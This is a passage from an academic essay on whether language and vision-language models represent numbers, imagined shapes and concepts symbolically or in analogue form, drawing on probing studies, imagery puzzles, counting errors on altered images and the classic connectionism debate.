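Spelling can affect similarity even when a model isn't asked a question. Embedding models turn a text into a single vector, so that a search engine, for example, can find passages with vectors similar to a query's. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 of these models 50 whole numbers and 50 decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 of the models, the similarity of the vectors correlated more strongly with the edit distance between the written numbers, counted in characters or in tokens, than with the difference between their values.

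For whole numbers alone, edit distance in characters had the stronger correlation in all 24 models. This result is even more one-sided than the one for whole numbers mixed with long decimals, so the mixture does not seem to have exaggerated the influence of spelling.

However, Opitz and Michail measured distance in value by subtraction. When Marjieh and colleagues used subtraction instead of the log-linear formula, the two distances together explained 57% of the variation in their models' ratings, down from 73%. A measure based on ratios might have narrowed the gap in the embedding models too, although it would need adjusting for negative numbers.

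Opitz and Michail also tested whether the vectors contained better information about quantities than the standard similarity formula could measure. They trained a linear probe, which changes the weight of each component of the vectors, to recover the true distances between measurements such as "2.5 metres" and "3 metres". The average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36.

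### Graded similarity from separate symbols

Graded similarity does not by itself show that a code is analogue. A map or a thermometer makes some things closer than others, but so does edit distance. The number 331 is no edits away from itself, one from 231, two from 357 and three from 904. A program could count the mismatched characters and rate similarity as high, medium or low without containing anything that rises with the size of the number.

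A symbolic system can also calculate how close two values are, so ratings that follow value don't require an analogue code. Ratings that follow spelling don't require a symbolic code either, because a network could represent each digit of 331 by a separate analogue quantity and compare the quantities one by one. Researchers have found something similar inside language models.

### Digits on a dial

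*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833. Wrong answers such as 633 or 823, where one digit is off, are more common than closer ones such as 831 or 834. If a model added noisy magnitudes, its wrong answers should cluster around the correct sum. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

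The same model showed no clear distance effect when it compared numbers. Levy and Geva gave Llama pairs that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose wrongly in 6 per cent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent of those that differed in the tens and 8 per cent of those that differed in the hundreds. On a noisy analogue scale, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest to tell apart.

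Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit from the models' activation vectors. These probes place the ten digits around a circle, with 9 next to 0, by giving each digit *t* the coordinates cos(2π*t*/10) and sin(2π*t*/10). After training on 1,800 numbers, the probes identified all the digits correctly in 91 per cent of new numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

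In Mistral, every digit is a separate token, so it would not be surprising if the network represented digits separately. But Llama receives each number up to 999 as a single token, so it must have learned from the way people use numbers that 331 contains two 3s and a 1.

To test whether Llama uses this code, Levy and Geva changed it while the model worked on sums such as "375 + 0 =". They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. Moving the 7 in 375 should therefore produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer for 15 per cent of changes to the hundreds or units and 10 per cent of changes to the tens, and about half of its answers were close. A similar change to a linear code for the whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit code clearly affects the answers, but the modest success rate means that other codes could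 also affect them. Levy and Geva accept that the network may contain several redundant codes.

A code of this kind is hard to classify as symbolic or analogue. It resembles the display on some old gas meters, which have separate dials for the hundreds, tens and units. Together, the dials work like a numeral, because they break the quantity into separate elements that can combine in a thousand ways. But on each dial, the pointer's angle increases with the digit until the pointer passes 9 and returns to 0.

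Whether the code is symbolic or analogue depends partly on how later layers use the angles. If they respond the same way to any angle near the one for 3, the circle only arranges ten symbols. If small changes in the angle affect their response, the angle is an analogue representation of the digit. Levy and Geva also used a separate probe for each place, so their results don't show whether a 3 in the hundreds place and a 3 in the tens place are the same element. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum would require them to be the same before calling the code language-like.

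Similarity ratings could provide further evidence. Edit distance makes 335 and 339 equally close to 330, while log-linear distance makes 335 closer. If digits are arranged on a circular dial, 9 is next to 0 and 5 is opposite it. A model that consistently rated 339 as more similar to 330 than 335 is would give some support to a circular code for digits.

### Waves that repeat across contexts

If a dial turns steadily as numbers increase, its pointer's vertical and horizontal positions each trace a wave. Several dials turning at different speeds can represent a number much more precisely than one. Suppose three dials complete a turn every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers. Going from 331 to 332 moves the first by 36 degrees, the second by 3.6 and the third by 0.36. The slowest dial gives the rough size of the number, but a little noise hides small differences. The fastest dial reliably shows the last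 digit but cannot distinguish 331 from 341. The slowest dial's sensitivity to noise might explain why a single circle with 2,000 positions, only 0.18 degrees apart, worked so badly.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports patterns of this kind in eight models from three families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the models' initial vectors for numbers were the same in all eight. The team also used a probe made of waves to read numbers from activations while models processed texts on subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most tests, the probe identified the exact number more than 90 per cent of the time, though it had not been trained on those numbers.

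In a small Llama model, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. The first result shows that some of the model's code for numbers stays the same in both contexts. The second is a warning that a probe trained in one context can pick up features that don't exist in another.

Standard tools can also miss information that is present. Štefánik and colleagues compared their wave probe with a general-purpose method for reading intermediate layers, using numbers that span several tokens. At the last token, the general-purpose method recovered earlier parts of the number at most about half the time, while the wave probe recovered the immediately preceding part 99 per cent of the time. The linear probe may likewise have missed information in the embedding models' vectors, so its weak result does not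 prove that they contain so little about quantities.

There is also some evidence that models use the waves. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers shifted its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer, which they had to know in advance. With the strength of the shift tuned for the best results, this corrected up to 30 per cent of the errors in multiplication and 42 per cent in division. The shift could not have corrected these errors if the later layers did not use the pattern.

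Regular peaks in a network's vectors are not enough to show that it has organised numbers in this way. People write round numbers more often than others, so counts of how often each number occurs in text also peak at regular intervals. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found such peaks in the raw counts, in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network. They trained linear probes to identify the last digit of a number from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer but stayed at chance for an LSTM trained on the same text.

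A peak at intervals of ten only requires that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors. If the vectors for each last digit are widely scattered, the groups overlap and a probe cannot separate them. The LSTM actually had the higher peak.

Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the numbers' usual frequencies. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. A model therefore must be trained on numbers in meaningful contexts, with related words and other numbers, before it arranges them usefully. Štefánik and colleagues avoid the problem with peaks because their probes recover the numbers themselves.

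### Logarithmic spacing and its use

In the preprint on Weber's law, Cacioli, an independent researcher, found that language models space numbers roughly by their logarithms, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. Neither dials nor waves would produce this spacing. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five simple sentences, averaged the vectors for each number and measured the distance between every pair. In Llama 3 8B, at the layers with the strongest pattern, differences between logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in these distances, while ordinary differences explained 14 to 32 per cent. Logarithmic differences also fitted the distances better in all 16 of the later layers in both main models, for lengths of time and space as well as for plain numbers.

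This finding is compatible with a code based on digits or waves, because the numbers tested could hardly have revealed one. Apart from 15, every number above 9 ended in 0. Cacioli did check whether the number of digits explained the spacing, and it accounted for only 8 to 15 per cent of the variation, against 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm. But this check does not rule out a code based on the digits themselves, since numbers of the same length, such as 20 and 90, can have different digits. Cacioli also points out that any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar results. The finding describes how far apart the vectors are and does not establish their format.

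It is also uncertain whether models use this spacing. Cacioli asked models to compare amounts such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and pushed their activations in the direction that best matched magnitude. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the push changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. (Cacioli gives the size of this later change as 0.1 percentage points in one place and 1.1 in another, but either is well below the change at layer 5.)

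The model may have used the magnitude despite the weak effect at layer 23. By that layer, attention may already have copied the relevant information to the position where the answer forms, so changing the original came too late. Levy and Geva made their changes at layer 3 to avoid this. Cacioli also tested only one direction, which a probe had found by fitting 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where countless other directions would have fitted them perfectly.

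Logarithmic spacing did not guarantee accurate comparisons. Llama's accuracy in comparing amounts such as "three dozen" rose with the ratio between them, from 75 per cent when they differed by 5 per cent to 89 per cent when one was three times the other. But when Llama and Mistral compared durations or distances, they scored between 47 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the spacing was just as logarithmic.

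However, the questions about durations and distances mixed units. Comparing one year with 200 days requires converting units as well as judging magnitude. The models' vectors did not reflect this conversion, since equal amounts in different units were further apart than different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned a version with a single unit but did not run it.

Mistral also scored exactly 50 per cent in one test with ordinary digits, apparently because it chose answers by their position. Yet it got at least 97 per cent right on the digit comparisons that Cacioli used in an earlier version of the intervention, so its failure probably depended on the form of the question. A network may be able to use an internal analogue arrangement for one form of a question but not for another.

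### What the labels int() and str() might have changed

Evidence from inside the networks suggests several explanations for why the labels affect similarity ratings. One is that the code itself changed. The label comes just before the number, so attention could carry it into the number's vector and replace information about magnitude with information about spelling. Researchers could test this by training new probes for value and for digits at the number's position under each label. If even a well-chosen probe recovered the value much less accurately after str(), that would support this explanation. The wave probes that worked on both recipes and sums make a complete change unlikely, but Štefánik and colleagues did not test them with these labels.

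Alternatively, the vector for 331 might contain both its digits and its magnitude, and the label might determine which of them later layers use. Marjieh and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8b. One predicted the edit distance between two numbers, which measures how differently they are spelled, and its predictions correlated 0.65 with the true distances. The other predicted the log-linear distance, which measures how far apart their values are, and its predictions correlated 0.92 with the true distances. Both kinds of information were therefore present at once.

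The spelling probe could not fully separate spelling from numerical value. Its predictions also had a correlation of 0.53 with log-linear distance. We would expect about 0.17 if the probe's errors were unrelated to value, because the true spelling and log-linear distances have a correlation of only 0.27.

These probes read the activations just before the model gave its rating, when it had probably already compared the two numbers. They show that the results of both comparisons were available, but not how the network had represented each number beforehand. The researchers also ran the probes only on the prompt without a label, so we don't know whether a label would change the results. A mixed code would be the better explanation if probes for digits and value worked equally well under both labels, but changing the magnitude affected ratings more after int() and changing the digits affected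 them more after str().

The third explanation is that the label changed which question the models answered. "How similar are 331 and 231?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify in what respect, and the label does. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o how "close" two numbers were instead of how "similar", its ratings moved towards the pattern for int(), although spelling still had a slight effect. GPT-4o's nearly perfect choice of test tubes also fits this explanation.

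If ambiguity is the whole cause, the labels should have no effect once the question is precise. To test this, a model could be asked to divide the smaller number by the larger, or to count the characters that differ, with each label in turn. If str() still shifted answers about value towards spelling, its effect would go beyond clarifying the question. Llama-3.1-8b's mistakes already suggest that ambiguity is not the only source of spelling effects, because the test-tube question had a right answer and the model gave the wrong one more than a third of the time.

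These explanations can overlap. A model that interprets "similar" as a question about spelling still needs information about the spelling, which it may get from a different part of a mixed code. An experimenter could look for where the label takes effect by copying activations from a run with str() into a run with int(). If replacing only the vectors for the numbers made the ratings follow spelling, the label must have changed those vectors. If the ratings kept following value until the experimenter also replaced the vectors at later positions, the difference would lie in how the model used the numbers or interpreted the question. Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether changing the activations in this way could switch a model from one type of number to the other.

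## Imagery and counting tasks given to AI models

In some imagery tasks, people combine several shapes and recognise what they form. Some language models now do this better than the average person, although many psychologists have thought it required a mental picture. Models that accept images often miscount the legs of an animal in a picture because they report how many legs such animals usually have. Both findings might suggest that these models use symbols where people use something more like pictures.

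### An umbrella made of letters

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published a set of puzzles designed so that nobody could identify the object being built until the last step. For example, turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left makes a dome, and attaching a capital J to the middle of its flat side adds a hooked handle, so the result looks like an umbrella. In 1990, Finke wrote that solving this kind of puzzle without imagery was "virtually impossible".

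In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 of these puzzles to people and language models. Twelve came from the 1989 study and 48 were new, so the models could not have memorised all the solutions. One hundred people each heard recordings of 15 puzzles and solved them without drawing, while the models read the instructions as text.

Many of the puzzles have more than one good answer. Three circles above a *v*, for instance, could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. Another 376 people therefore rated how well each answer described a drawing of the final shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a *b* joined to a *d*, even when told not to. To correct for this, McCarty and Morales rated every answer themselves and averaged their ratings with the others, so their ratings make up half of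 each score. They knew the intended answers, and they acknowledge that this probably helps explain why they gave top marks more often than the other raters.

| Who solved the puzzles | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, generating images | 2.04 |
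| GPT-4.1, generating images | 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.91 |

McCarty and Morales conclude that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the o3 models outperformed people. The evidence for o3 itself is weaker, because its p-value of 0.0067 is above the 0.0028 threshold they set to allow for multiple comparisons. None of the four open-weight models they tested reached the human average. No model solved all 12 original puzzles, so the successful models were probably not just repeating published answers.

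o3 attempted all 60 puzzles both in one conversation and with a new conversation for each puzzle. Its performance did not differ significantly between the two, so it does not seem to have relied on practice with earlier puzzles. This result provides little evidence about cognitive penetrability, because the earlier puzzles contain no information that should change what a turned D looks like.

### From solving the puzzle to the format

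McCarty and Morales discuss three accounts of how anyone solves these puzzles. On the pictorial account, the solver builds a mental picture and reads the answer off it. On the propositional account, which their title supports, reasoning with descriptions is enough. A third account distinguishes object imagery, which represents what things look like, from spatial imagery, which represents where they are. The puzzles might then require only spatial imagery, and a language model could have learned spatial relations from text.

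Their argument for a non-pictorial format starts from the premise that language models work by manipulating text and have nothing like a mental picture. Some of them nevertheless solve the puzzles as well as people do. A picture is therefore unnecessary, and human success on the puzzles is no longer good evidence that people use one. (People might still use pictures, just as someone can drive to a shop that is close enough to walk to.)

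In a later conference poster, *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) ask whether "language and reasoning alone" could solve such tasks. Here "language" can mean either the medium of the task or the format of the models' internal representations. The models received and answered the puzzles in language, but it doesn't follow that they represented the shapes in a language-like format.

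Two simple programs show the difference. One stores the D as a description, "straight side on the left, curve on the right". To turn the D left, it replaces "left" with "bottom" and "right" with "top". It then adds "hooked line below" and looks for an object with a matching description. The other program stores the D as a set of points and moves each point from (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). It then adds the points of the J and compares the whole arrangement with stored outlines. Both programs take the same text and answer "umbrella". A neural network could work like either program, and in the second case it could represent the coordinates as analogue quantities in its activations.

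Success on the puzzles therefore rules out only systems that could not have solved them. McCarty and Morales cite earlier evidence that models trained only on text can acquire representations of spatial concepts. Such a model could represent height in the imagined figure as a position along a direction without having received a picture. That representation would be analogue but not necessarily depictive.

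### What written reasoning and images contribute

GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when it used minimal reasoning. This suggests it solved many puzzles by writing out intermediate steps. For example, it could write that the flat side of the D is now at the bottom, then refer back to that sentence when adding the J. People had to keep the figure in their heads, so some of the model's advantage may come from being able to write down its steps.

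The written steps are symbolic, but the activations that produce them need not be. Before the model can write that the flat side is at the bottom, the network has to work this out. It could apply a verbal rule or transform an analogue layout, and the sentence would be the same. Writing out steps also gives the network more computation, so we would expect less reasoning to lower the score whichever method the network uses.

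McCarty and Morales thought generating images might help the models, especially if the pictorial account was correct. They asked some models to draw the figure at the first step and then modify the drawing at each later step. In one puzzle, the model had to draw two capital Bs, mirror the left one, overlay their vertical lines and add a *v* on top, which makes a butterfly. Drawing lowered o3's score and made little difference to the scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

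This result is weak evidence against the pictorial account, because the image generator may have drawn badly. If it mirrored the wrong B, every later drawing would contain the mistake. A person who draws badly would also do worse if she had to rely on her sketches. The models may also have misread the drawings. *Hyperphantasia* (2025), which tested models that accept images on a set of visual puzzles, found that they often failed to interpret slightly unfamiliar pictures even when the task was visually simple. It also found no consistent ability to visualise across its four types of puzzle, so success with letters may not carry over to other imagery tasks.

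An experimenter could separate these problems by giving the model a correct drawing after every step. If the model then scored higher than it did with text alone, poor drawing probably caused the earlier drop. Even so, a useful drawing on a screen would not show that the network had anything picture-like in its activations.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all accept images as well as text, which is another difficulty for the claim that the successful models rely only on language. Training on images could have taught them what a turned D looks like. McCarty and Morales reply that such models still convert images into vectors that are "not visual in nature", but a vector can be analogue without being visual.

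A model trained only on text would test the purely linguistic explanation more cleanly. Two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, accept only text, and neither reached the human average. They may just be weaker models, so their scores don't show that training on images is necessary. But no text-only model in the study outperformed people, which would have been the strongest evidence for the linguistic explanation.

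### People without mental images

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report having no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia. Earlier studies found that these people do almost as well as others on imagery tasks, and they tend to report using verbal strategies. McCarty and Morales argue that if the pictorial account were correct, people with aphantasia should be unable to do these tasks.

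McCarty and Morales also gave their own 100 participants a questionnaire that rated the vividness of their mental images from 16 to 80. One person had the minimum rating and came fifth in the puzzles. Of the seven people with the most vivid imagery, three scored above the median on the puzzles and four scored well below it. Across all participants, the correlation between vividness and performance was −0.17, which was not statistically significant.

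McCarty and Morales acknowledge that one successful participant can't establish much about aphantasia. The lack of a positive correlation across the whole group is more informative, but it concerns what people experience. Morales and three other researchers have elsewhere raised the possibility that someone could use a pictorial representation without being conscious of it. People's reports of verbal strategies are also uncertain evidence, since such reports seemed unreliable in the mental rotation experiments.

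Spatial imagery is another possible explanation. Some studies have found that people with aphantasia have trouble remembering what objects look like but not where they are. They could solve the umbrella puzzle by tracking the positions of lines and curves without picturing them. Those positions could be represented in an analogue format, so performing well without conscious pictures does not mean that someone is using symbols.

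### Dogs with five legs

Vision-language models, which accept images along with text, can be tested on questions where the right answer is visible in a picture but conflicts with what they have learned about the world. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of their answers matched the one that would normally be right. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, they were right only 2 per cent of the time.

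Newer models score higher but have the same problem. GPT-5 reached 31 per cent on the same test. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on altered images of several kinds and found that counting was one of the tasks where models most often gave the usual answer.

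| Test | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, Vo and colleagues | 100% | 17% |
| Sixteen models, Alzahrani and colleagues | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-5, *Seeing What Is Actually There* | 78% | 47% |
| People, Alzahrani and colleagues | 99% | 98% |

The tests used different images and questions, so the rows don't measure progress over time. In the second test, 77 per cent of the models' wrong answers about altered images were the usual number. If the models were merely bad at counting, their wrong answers should have varied more.

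The errors seem to begin when a model recognises the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in the questions with general words such as "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, cropping the animal images to show mainly the legs, accuracy more than doubled to 38 per cent.

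People make similar errors if they have too little time to look. When Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals to one group for 0.2 seconds, the group gave the right number half the time and the usual number about a third of the time. A group that had two seconds was right 94 per cent of the time. Relying on knowledge about animals therefore does not show that a system lacks a visual representation of them.

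### Knowledge that resists a warning

Pylyshyn argued that people in map-scanning experiments used what they knew about seeing to produce the right response times. Vision-language models likewise seem to use what they have learned about dogs when asked to count the legs of a dog in a picture. In both cases, a pattern that might seem to come from how a system represents an image comes at least partly from knowledge about what the image shows. Pylyshyn's participants were right to use their knowledge because they had been asked to imagine a scene, but the models had an actual picture to consult.

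However, the models' errors hardly seem to result from knowledge when judged by the test of cognitive penetrability. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. An experimenter who knew only about these small gains might attribute the errors to a fixed visual mechanism.

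When a model miscounts, its wrong answer depends on what the picture shows. It usually gives four for a dog's legs, two for a bird's legs and three for the stripes of the Adidas logo. As with the pulses from Pylyshyn's Morse code box, the pattern makes sense only in terms of what is represented. The knowledge behind the errors is probably in the weights, which would make these results a real example of entrenched knowledge that prompts don't override.

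Stronger hints changed the models' answers more, but didn't always make them much more accurate. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10 to 61 per cent. But every test picture showed exactly one extra leg, so GPT-4.1 could have improved by adding one to the usual number instead of counting. The other model, o4-mini, stopped relying on the usual number, which fell from 97 to 13 per cent of its answers, but it still couldn't count the legs and was right only 8 per cent of the time.

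Sometimes a prompt does determine whether a model reports what a picture shows or what is usually true of the object. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with questions about either the object's colour in the picture or its usual colour. The main analyses include only cases where a model answered both questions correctly, so they don't show how often models can do this. In those cases, the same picture produced "blue" or "red" depending on the question, so both pieces of information were available to the model.

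### Why the visual format remains uncertain

If a model says that a dog pictured with five legs has four, its knowledge of dogs has outweighed the picture, but the answer doesn't show whether the model represents either one in symbolic or analogue form. The knowledge could be a stored symbol for four, or a typical dog shape with positions for four legs. The model could likewise represent the number of legs in the picture as a discrete symbol or as a position on a scale.

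The errors in Alzahrani and colleagues' test are only weak evidence for symbols. A model that combined two analogue magnitudes, like the person in the earlier example who expected 60 dots and registered 72, should often answer with a number in between. The models gave the usual number for 39 per cent of the altered images and some other wrong number for only 11 per cent. But there is no whole number between four and five, and a strong expectation would hide any blending. Suppose a model's expectation is 4 legs, with a typical error of 0.2, and its estimate from the image is 5, with a typical error of 0.5. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives (25 × 4 + 4 × 5)/29, or about 4.1, which the model would report as "four". Objects whose usual number is less certain, such as the petals on a flower, would make a better test, because blending should then produce more answers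 in between.

Accuracy on the altered images also fell as the correct number increased, from 69 per cent for two items to 20 per cent for seven or more. An analogue magnitude that becomes less precise for larger numbers could explain this, but so could a symbolic procedure that counts items one at a time and occasionally misses one.

Researchers have found signs that the right information is present inside the models but has too little influence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Alzahrani and colleagues measured 35 per cent more attention to the altered parts when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identified 20 attention heads (separate attention operations within the layers) that favour answers based on the picture over those based on knowledge. In Gemma 3, these heads typically gave the relevant object over four times as much attention as the background.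 Such measurements indicate where a model gets its information, but not how it encodes a number.

Vo and colleagues looked for a representation of the number of legs inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small model made up of a vision network and a language network. A probe on the vision network's output could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95 per cent of the time. The complete model was right half the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every picture. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language network overrides accurate visual information. This may be too simple, since the complete model was right only 66 per cent of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, where knowledge about animals could not interfere. The five-legged pictures had also gone through an additional round of editing, so the probe may have detected traces of that instead of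 the extra leg. Even if it detected the leg, the probe only had to separate two groups of pictures, which it could do whether the vision network represented four and five as unrelated clusters or as neighbouring points on a scale.

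## Whether a representation that changes with context can still be a symbol

A language model computes a different vector for a word in almost every sentence, because attention mixes in information from other words. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that a symbol must make the same contribution wherever it occurs. If so, the later layers of a language model seem to contain no symbols, whatever the model outputs. Researchers had a similar argument in the 1980s, when they debated whether neural networks could explain human thought.

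### Why symbols need a stable meaning

The best-known version of the requirement comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They observe that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explain this by supposing that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions. The explanation works only if the parts keep their meaning when they move, so each part must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression that contains it.

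Reasoning also depends on symbols keeping the same meaning across contexts. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion does not follow if "slower than" means something different in each premise, even if the two meanings are similar. "Furrier than" resembles "slower than" in that both are transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about how turtles compare with Ferraris.

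Fodor and Pylyshyn think people overestimate how much the meaning of a word varies. "Chicken" means an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat", but they say the word has two meanings and the context selects one. If "feed the" could create the animal meaning, we would also say "feed the pork" about a pig.

Analogue representations need the same stability. A system could reach the conclusion about turtles by placing all three things on a scale of speed, but only if the scale stayed the same between comparisons. Someone who doesn't notice that a voltmeter's range has changed will misread the voltage. If a network's representations had no stable meaning, this would count against both symbolic and analogue formats.

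### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky (1988) worked through the suggestion in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, using an imaginary network whose units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "brown liquid touching porcelain" and "upright container with a handle". The subtraction removes the container and leaves the other three. But these features represent coffee as it is in a cup, so starting with a can of coffee or a coffee tree would give a different result. Lormand (1991) describes these results in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* as burnt-smelling granules in the shape of a cylinder for the can, and brown beans hanging in mid-air for the tree.

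Smolensky concluded that such a network has no single vector for coffee, only a family of vectors that resemble one another. The context of a symbol in a written sentence is the other symbols around it, but in the network context also changes the symbol internally. He was still willing to call each vector a symbol, because he thought their common features let them function almost like identical copies.

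The main objection is that the meaning of a complex expression should depend on the meanings of its parts. But if the pattern for coffee means one thing in "cup with coffee" and another in "tree with coffee", we have to understand the whole expression before we know what the part means. Lormand thinks this is a plausible reason to deny that the pattern is a genuine part of a larger symbol, though he does not think it applies to the coffee example. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that appealing to a family resemblance does not help until someone says what kind of resemblance would keep the inference about turtles valid.

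### A change of form or a change of meaning

Many English speakers pronounce "the" differently in "the apple" and "the pear" because of the word that follows, but "the" contributes the same meaning to both phrases. The classical requirement concerns meaning, so it allows the physical pattern to vary as long as the system treats the variants as the same word.

This reply only partly covers the coffee example, in which the vectors also differ in meaning, with one standing for a hot liquid and another for beans. Lormand argues that Smolensky mislabelled them. The pattern left over from the cup means something like "hot brown liquid with a burnt odour that touches porcelain" in any context. To represent the liquid and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need something else to group them, which might well be an ordinary, context-independent symbol for coffee.

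Smolensky could answer that shared features group the different coffee patterns together. Whether they do depends on how later units respond to those features. A unit that responds to a burnt odour could treat the liquid in the cup and the granules in the can alike, but it would miss the unroasted beans on the tree. Listing the features in each pattern is therefore not enough to settle whether the network has a symbol for coffee.

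### Recovering a symbol from a changing vector

Smolensky also developed a more exact way to combine vectors, the tensor product representation. It uses one vector for each item (the filler) and one for each position that an item can occupy (the role). To put an item in a position, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. It then adds up the results for all the items:

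*T* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Here *f* is a filler, *r* is its role and ⊗ stands for the multiplication. Suppose that the filler for Anna is (1, 2) and the filler for Ben is (3, 1). The role of the person who sees is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of the person seen is (0.8, −0.6). To represent "Anna saw Ben" (leaving out the verb for simplicity), the network calculates:

- Anna as the person who sees: (1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)
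- Ben as the person seen: (3 × 0.8, 3 × −0.6, 1 × 0.8, 1 × −0.6) = (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)
- The sum: (3, −1, 2, 1)

To find out who did the seeing, the network applies the role (0.6, 0.8) to each half of the sum. The first half gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is Anna. The same method works in other sentences, including one with Carl, whose filler is (0, 5):

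| Sentence | Vector for the sentence | Role applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna saw Ben | (3, −1, 2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 2), Anna |
| Anna saw Carl | (0.6, 0.8, 5.2, −1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 2), Anna |
| Ben saw Anna | (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 2), Anna |

Anna occurs in all three sentences, but all four numbers change each time. An experimenter looking for a fixed pattern of activity that meant "Anna" would not find one. The network can still recover Anna exactly, because the two role vectors are at right angles and each has length 1.

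If the roles overlap, the choice of operation matters more. Changing the role of the person seen to (1, 0) turns the vector for "Anna saw Ben" into (3.6, 0.8, 2.2, 1.6). Applying (0.6, 0.8) as before gives (2.8, 2.6), which is closer to Ben than to Anna. Applying (0, 1.25) instead gives (1, 2), which is exactly Anna's vector. The combined vector contains the information about Anna, but only a network that performs the second operation will recover it correctly.

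### Symbols without separate parts

The word "Anna" has its own place in a written sentence, but no unit or group of units in the tensor product represents only Anna. The philosopher Tim van Gelder therefore argued that such networks could explain why thoughts are systematically related without using symbols that contain other symbols.

Lormand compares such vectors to abbreviations. A system can store information in abbreviated form, but to apply a general rule such as "if what I want is in a container, find the container", it first has to recover the item and the container. He argues that it then has separate symbols. This is a good argument if the network recovers them one by one. A network might instead transform the whole vector in a single step. Lormand thinks it would then have to learn every case separately, but one calculation can apply to every filler. For example, the matrix that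 swaps the two roles turns "Anna saw Ben" into "Ben saw Anna", and would do the same for any other pair of people.

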